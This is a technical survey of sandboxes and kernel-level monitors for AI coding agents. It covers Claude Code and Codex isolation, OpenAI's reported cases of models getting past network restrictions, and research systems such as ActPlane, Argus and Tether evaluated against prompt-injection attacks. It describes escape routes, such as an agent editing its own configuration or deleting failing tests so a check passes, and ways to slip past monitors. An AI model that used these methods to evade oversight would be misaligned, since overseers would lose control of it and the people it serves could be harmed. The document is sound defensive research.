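Claude Code and Codex can both run on a developer's computer, where a mistake could affect personal files and passwords. Their makers chose similar boundaries.

| | Claude Code's command sandbox | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to files | Only in the working folder | Only in the working folder and temporary folders |
| Network | Only through a proxy that checks the domain | Off by default, with optional domain rules |
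| Enforcement on macOS | Seatbelt, the system's own sandbox | Seatbelt |
| Enforcement on Linux | bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the system | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Who approves exceptions | The user or an automatic reviewer | The user or an automatic reviewer |

File and network restrictions depend on each other, according to Anthropic. A compromised agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys, while one with unrestricted file access could change system files, escape the sandbox and so gain network access.

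The boundary may cover only part of the agent. Claude Code's command sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but its built-in file tools and any add-on tools run directly on the computer. For agents that work without permission prompts, Anthropic recommends running the whole process inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the sandbox.

An attack can also escape the sandbox later through a file. If an agent can edit its own configuration, it can add a command that runs outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the agent. Codex therefore makes its configuration folder read-only, even inside the working folder. Anthropic's broader sandbox also blocks several such files, but on Linux the list is fixed at launch and leaves out any that the agent creates afterwards. Anthropic advises users to review these files after unattended work.

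Checks can start too late as well. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a malicious project could run a command before the user answered. Claude Code now reads the settings only after the user agrees to trust the project.

Claude Cowork's virtual machine provides a stronger boundary, but it also prevents security software on the host from inspecting what happens inside, just as gVisor does to Tetragon. Anthropic reviewed its incidents and found that widely used hypervisors and system call filters had been dependable, while the flaws were in the software it had built around them. A company that builds an agent should probably expect the same and focus most of its testing on the proxies and approval code it writes itself.

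### Official guidance on agents

The six agencies recommend securing agents through existing security practices, including zero trust. They advise organisations to put high-risk agents in separate domains, keep agents from changing logs, and use segmentation to limit the damage when an agent fails.

The guidance on identity is stricter than the Agent Sandbox example. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and systems should refuse any agent that isn't in a trusted register. This makes impersonation harder but doesn't prevent prompt injection. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker misuses a purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action is logged under a trusted identity.

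The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, and give network egress as an example. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If every connection required approval, the prompts would soon cause the fatigue that Anthropic describes. The advice is easier to follow if the allow-list covers routine destinations and people review only unusual ones.

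The guidance offers recommendations and scenarios but no measurements. Its broadest recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". If customers' documents are confidential, this would rule out the example company's agent, however carefully the company segmented its network.

### Requiring more than one compromise

OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models had got past network restrictions in its research environment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported another case in September, after the company had strengthened its controls. After the first disclosure, OpenAI adopted a requirement to design the isolation of its riskier workloads so that a single compromise of a workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

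The requirement limits what one compromise can add to the blast radius. It is less strict than keeping the internet out of the blast radius entirely, because it allows a route to the internet that takes two separate compromises. But it applies to supporting services as well as to the agent, and administrators often give those services wider access.

Suppose C gets its libraries from the company's package store, P. C's own policy permits internet connections only to the model service, so the result depends mainly on P.

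| How packages reach P | What an intruder who controls only P can reach outside |
|---|---|
| P may connect to any site | The whole internet |
| P connects through a separate proxy that permits only downloads from package sites | Downloads from those sites |
| A separate program downloads approved packages and copies them to P, which can't open connections | Nothing |

The first design fails the requirement. The second meets it if the proxy's rules are narrow enough, and the third removes P's outside access. The downloading program in the third design still handles strangers' files, so it needs a strict policy of its own, and C shouldn't be able to connect to it. The same analysis applies to P's connections to other internal networks.

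The company also has to consider what counts as a single compromise. If P and the proxy share a host or an administrator password, an intruder could gain control of both by exploiting one kernel flaw or stealing that password.

OpenAI gives no figures on how well its controls meet the requirement. It is investing in automated tests in which its own models probe the boundaries with simulated attacks. These tests should include routes through several services, because an agent that keeps trying alternatives may find a second weakness after the first. The second barrier is most useful if someone detects the first compromise and stops the agent before it gets through.

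## Experiments with kernel-level policies on AI agents

People usually give an AI agent its instructions in ordinary language, such as "run the tests before committing". The kernel handles much smaller events, such as a process starting a program, opening a file or connecting to an address. To enforce the instruction, someone has to work out which sequences of events would break it. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams built systems that try to connect such instructions to kernel events and tested them on real agents.

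### How much of an instruction file the kernel can check

Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. Zheng and colleagues surveyed these files in 64 popular public projects before building ActPlane, a system that enforces such instructions with eBPF. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and classified them, and people checked a sample of 100. About 64% of the statements were policies, which require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does, and the rest described the project.

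| What it takes to check a policy | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain a change before making it |
| Reading the contents of a file | 38% | Declare variables in a certain way |
| One event | 29% | Never edit code copied from another project |
| Several events | 16% | Run the tests before committing |

The survey counts the last three rows, or 83% of policies, as observable by the system. That is generous, because ActPlane doesn't examine file contents and so can enforce only the 607 policies (45%) in the last two rows.

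Most of the observable policies are also too vague to enforce as written. Only 26.4% name every command and path that a rule would need. Another 64.2% depend on the project, such as which command runs "the tests", and 9.4% depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved a change. Among policies that involve several events, 95% depend on the project or task. An administrator who has never read the project couldn't write most of these rules. The agent has usually read it already, so Zheng and colleagues let an agent write them.

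### Turning "run the tests before committing" into a rule

Suppose the example company also uses an agent to maintain its Python code, which it tests with the command `pytest`. The company wants the agent to commit, or save a version of the project with Git, only when the current code has passed the tests. To enforce this, the kernel has to remember whether the tests ran, whether they passed, and whether any Python file has changed since then.

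In ActPlane's language, the rule could look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "company-agent"

rule tests-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
           since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest and fix any failures, then commit."
```

The first line attaches the label `AGENT` to the agent's process, and the programs it starts inherit the label. `exits 0` means that the test command reported success. The rule then responds to events as follows:

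| Event | Can the agent commit afterwards? |
|---|---|
| The agent edits `convert.py` | No |
| `pytest` runs and a test fails | No |
| The agent corrects `convert.py` | No |
| `pytest` runs and every test passes | Yes |
| The agent edits `report.py` | No |

The rule captures only part of what the instruction means. An agent could delete a failing test, after which `pytest` would report success. It could also commit with its own Git program under another name, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the rule would miss.

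### How ActPlane enforces its rules

ActPlane works in five steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a privileged process loads the eBPF programs and a first set of rules, called higher-authority rules.
2. An agent reads the project's instructions and writes further rules. A compiler turns them into compact tables for the eBPF programs.
3. At each relevant event, the eBPF programs update the labels on processes, files and network addresses, and check the rules.
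4. If the event breaks a rule, ActPlane notifies the agent, blocks the operation or kills the process, depending on the rule.
5. The agent receives the text after `because`, which tells it what to do instead.

Labels record where information may have gone. If a file of passwords has a label, any process that reads the file gets the label, and so do the files that process writes and the programs that read them. A rule that bars labelled processes from connecting to the internet will then stop a script that an agent wrote ten minutes earlier, after reading the passwords. The method is coarse, because the rule blocks a labelled process even if the data it sends is unrelated to the passwords. Labels also accumulate, so an agent that works for a long time may end up unable to do much.

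The agent can add rules but can't remove or weaken the higher-authority ones, much as a program can only add to its own Landlock restrictions. An agent taken over by a prompt injection while writing rules may write useless ones, but the higher-authority rules still apply. Protection against a compromised agent depends entirely on the rules loaded before it starts. The agent's own rules only help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes.

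OpenAI's Codex translated all 607 enforceable policies into rules that the compiler accepted, at about 3 cents each. A rule that compiles can still be wrong. Of the clauses in these rules, 66% only notify the agent, while 34% block an operation or kill a process.

### Tests of ActPlane

The first test used 38 rules from the survey. For each rule, an agent generated two sequences of work that followed it and three that broke it, giving 76 compliant sequences and 114 violations. The violations happened in a direct tool call, in a script, or inside a program that looked harmless. A good system should respond to every violation and to none of the compliant sequences.

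| System | Violations handled | Compliant sequences left alone | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reviews tool calls | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns that match tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

The first three systems check what the agent asks its tools to do, so they caught almost no violations inside harmless-looking programs. ActPlane's explanations mattered even more than its position in the kernel. It detected about three-quarters of the violations with or without them, but the agent then complied after 97.7% of detections with explanations and 31.4% without. A bare "permission denied" doesn't indicate whether the agent should run the tests, ask the user or give up.

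However, the scoring favours explanations. The language model that judged the results was instructed to count a violation as handled if the agent received a notice about it, even if the forbidden action had already happened, so the 75.8% is not a containment rate. The judge also counted unnecessary notices as errors, which probably explains much of the drop in compliant sequences left alone, from 75 to 58.

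A separate experiment suggests that unexplained restrictions can make agents fail more often and cost more to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under restrictions that the agents encountered only as ordinary errors. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The policy made seven of the tasks impossible, which could account for up to 7.9 points of the drop. The agents tended to run out of time or deliver a wrong solution instead of stopping early. The researchers didn't test whether explaining the restrictions would have helped.

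ActPlane's safety test used OpenAgentSafety, a third-party benchmark of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. A language model read each task's description and wrote a policy before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behavior in 78 of these, or 74%. Its rules also triggered on 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without ActPlane.

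Each task in this set is a request for an unsafe action, so its description often names the file or command that needs protection. A description of the company's invoice job would not mention an instruction that a stranger hid in an invoice, so the 74% figure is better evidence about unsafe requests than about prompt injection. In the 28 tasks that ActPlane missed, the harm was in a chat message, in the contents of a file, or inside another service.

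ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by up to 8.4%. Single operations slowed down far more. With 100 rules, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58. This adds little to an agent's total time, because the agent mostly waits for the language model. The measurements triggered no rules, so they don't include the time it takes to handle violations.

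### Argus and the user's request

ActPlane needs someone to write a policy. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) presents Argus, which derives a policy from what the user asks the agent to do, such as combining the files in `invoices/` into a spreadsheet.

1. Argus records the request as it arrives from the keyboard, the command line or another approved input. Text from documents and tools never counts as a request.
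2. A language model lists the files and sites that the request names, and what the user wants done with them. Argus discards any file or site that doesn't appear word for word in the request.
3. The agent can also work freely in its own folder and contact sites on a general allow-list, such as a package store.
4. If a process tries to send data somewhere else, or to change a file outside these limits, an eBPF program pauses the process before the operation takes effect.
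5. Ordinary code compares the operation with the permissions. If nothing matches, a second language model judges whether the task requires it.
6. If the answer is no, Argus kills that process and any processes it started. The agent keeps running, finds that its command failed, and can try another way. By default, Argus ends the session after ten such interventions.

Argus also tracks which processes have read passwords, keys or other files that the administrator lists as sensitive. These processes can't use the general allow-list without a further check. Otherwise the agent could upload a password to a code host that the policy permits.

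If an invoice contained hidden text telling the company's document agent to send a file to a stranger's server, Argus would pause the connection. But Argus might not stop the agent from copying other customers' documents into the spreadsheet, because reading ordinary files and writing in the working folder don't need approval.

### Results on Argus's test set

Kashyap and colleagues built their own test set, ORBIT, with 126 attack runs and 43 benign ones. Its nine groups of attacks include stealing credentials, running unwanted commands, leaking information and trying to switch off the monitor. Most hide instructions in content the agent reads. The agent runs real shell commands, and ORBIT checks for a specific file or network event to decide whether an attack worked, so Argus's own alerts don't affect the score. The team repeated each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful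 if it worked at least once.

The counts below follow from the published results for each group of attacks.

| Model | Successful attacks without Argus (of 126) | With Argus (of 126) | False alarms (of 43 benign runs) | User tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 123 | 49 | 0 | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 35 | 2 | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78 | 47 | 12 | 97.6% |

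With Argus running, an average of 74.1% of attacks failed. This includes attacks that the model itself refused to carry out, so it overstates what Argus contributed. Without Argus, about 40% of all the attacks in the table failed, so the gain was about 34 percentage points. Kashyap and colleagues report a gain of 28.6 points because most of their totals leave out the 15 attempts to switch off the monitor, none of which disabled Argus.

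Argus did best against attacks that produce unusual events, such as running an unexpected program or connecting to a strange address. For every model, at least 73% of attacks failed in the groups that tried to run commands, steal credentials or misuse the logs of automated software builds. Argus did much worse when attacks used web pages, local files or search results, because legitimate work involves the same operations. For every model except Opus, 20% to 47% of the attacks in those groups failed.

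Six of the attacks probed Argus's own authorisation rules. With Argus running, three of the six still worked against every model except Opus. On Sonnet, two had worked without Argus. Six attacks is a small sample, but the result is a reason for caution because the most realistic attackers are those who study the defence.

Killing one process instead of ending the session seems to work well. The share of user tasks that agents completed fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average with Argus. CaMeL, an earlier defence that restricts which tools an agent can call and with what data, stopped 54.8% of the attacks on GPT-5.1, fairly close to Argus's 61.1%. But with CaMeL, the agent completed only 77% of its tasks. Argus takes about 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent, but the total delay is less clear because Kashyap and colleagues don't report how long a paused process waits for the second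 language model.

### Observing agents without blocking them

Other systems only record what an agent does. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines two records: the agent's conversation with its language model, which eBPF programs copy before encryption, and the files, programs and connections that the kernel handled. It links an action to a reply from the model if the right process performed the action, if the action followed the reply within a fraction of a second, or if both contain the same file name or address. A second language model then checks the combined record for anything that doesn't fit the task.

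In one trial, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model identified the attack, but only after the file had been sent. AgentSight's record would help an investigator more than a list of blocked connections, because it shows what the agent had read just before acting.

AgentSight also found problems that no access rule would forbid. One agent kept repeating a web search with the same mistake. In a team of six coding agents, some were delayed because they needed the same files. AgentSight slowed the agents by an average of 2.9%, based on three runs of each of three tasks. The problems were found in case studies, which don't measure how often the second model would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

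*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks an agent's influence through files. In one test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it. An unrelated program on the same machine read the file tens of seconds after the agent had finished its main work. Agent-Warden connected the program to the agent, but a tool that recorded only the agent's own application did not. Agent-Warden reconstructed the chain in all 30 runs of each configuration and slowed the work by 0.2% to 3.5%.

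In the example company too, the document agent could leave a malicious file in a folder that an unrelated program processes every night. The harm would then happen after the agent had stopped. If the machine restarted in the meantime, Agent-Warden would lose the link between the file and the agent, because it keeps its labels only in memory. It also can't follow the file to another host.

### Asking a person, or trying the command first

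The same team added blocking in a second system, *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026). A language model proposes one of three settings for each protected file or folder, and a person makes the final choice. The agent can use the file or folder normally, can't use it at all, or can use it but loses network access afterwards. ContractWarden makes the agent wait until the policy is in place.

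The third setting could cut off the document agent's internet access when it opens a customer's file. But the agent would also lose its connection to the language model, unless the model ran on the same machine or the company built a separate, trusted route to it.

Cui and colleagues ran 19 tests on ContractWarden, which passed all 570 runs. They also ran ActPlane once on each test. It passed 9, partly passed 4 and failed 3, and for the other 3 it either lacked the feature or worked differently. For example, ActPlane didn't check data sent over a connection that was already open when the process read a protected file. Cui and colleagues accept that the 19 tests fit their own system better than ActPlane. In their separate tests of heavy file use, ActPlane's overhead was 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical one, much higher than its developers had measured. These tests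 do almost nothing except open and read files, so an ordinary agent would slow down far less.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), from Google, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It translates the resulting system calls into simpler actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one", and makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits every action. Labels stay with data when it is copied, so an agent can upload a harmless status report, but if it then copies customer records into the report, Tether blocks the same upload command.

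Because Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, the team could prove general statements about them, such as that no sequence of permitted actions can bring data labeled "secret" into the agent's working memory. The proof covers the policy but not the translation from system calls to actions. An AI attacker succeeded against an early version 40% of the time, partly because the translation did not account for hard links. After two rounds of fixes, the attacker no longer succeeded.

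On two sets of agent recordings made by other researchers, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could fully trace, but also blocked 4.7% of benign runs. Claude Code's automatic reviewer caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of benign runs.

Tether cannot fully trace many of the recordings. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the recordings in one set and 22.1% in the other require understanding a file's contents, which no formal monitor can do. Tether could intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5% only by banning all background processes and databases. The team also adjusted the policy after trying it on recordings from the benchmarks, so the 4.7% figure may be too low for new work.

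### Who writes the policy and what counts as success

| System | Who sets the policy | What it relies on besides the kernel and its own software | What its main test counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | An agent, within rules loaded earlier | The author of the earlier rules | The agent learns of a violation, or ActPlane stops an unsafe action |
| Argus | A program that reads the user's request | The user, and a second model in unclear cases | The attack has no effect, whatever the reason |
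| ContractWarden | A person, with suggestions from a model | That person's judgement | The kernel behaves as expected in 19 situations |
| Tether | Developers, with help from a model | Correct labels on sensitive files | Tether blocks an attack that it can trace |

ActPlane's 74%, Argus's 74.1% and Tether's 100% therefore can't be ranked. They measure different things on different attacks.

A policy's main weakness also depends on who writes it. A person can understand a task better than a program that looks for file names, but may approve too much after many requests. Argus avoids this fatigue but relies on the user being trustworthy. In the company's document service, the users are strangers who upload files, and a malicious one could simply ask for the harmful action. An agent that writes its own rules has the most information about the project, but it is also the workload most likely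 to be compromised.

Kashyap and colleagues designed some or all of their own tests, as did the ActPlane and ContractWarden teams. Developers tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when they built the defence. This can matter a lot, as when ActPlane passed only 9 of 19 tests designed by another team. Outside test sets help, but the policy must also be written without reference to them. ActPlane's safety test is better than Tether's in this respect, because the model that wrote the policies read only the task descriptions, not earlier results.

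### Harm through remote tools

Agents often act through services on other machines. Suppose the company's agent is allowed to use an online accounting service, and a prompt injection leads it to change a supplier's bank details there. The kernel on the agent's machine handles an encrypted connection to a permitted address, just as it would for a legitimate change. The change itself happens on the accounting service's computers, where the company's eBPF programs can't run.

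In some of ActPlane's 28 misses, the policy had a rule against the intended harm, but the agent caused it by uploading a file to another service or changing a database in another container. Argus can check whether the user's request named the accounting service, but it doesn't check what the service does with each request. Tether can read requests in its proxy, though in the experiments it decrypted only traffic to simulated services.

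A request-level proxy like the one that Claude Code uses for Git could refuse the change to the bank details, if someone had written a rule for it. Writing such rules requires knowing which of the accounting service's functions each task needs, and the service may have hundreds. A simpler option is to give the agent an account on the service that can read invoices but can't edit suppliers. The accounting service then enforces the limit, even if the agent's machine is completely compromised.
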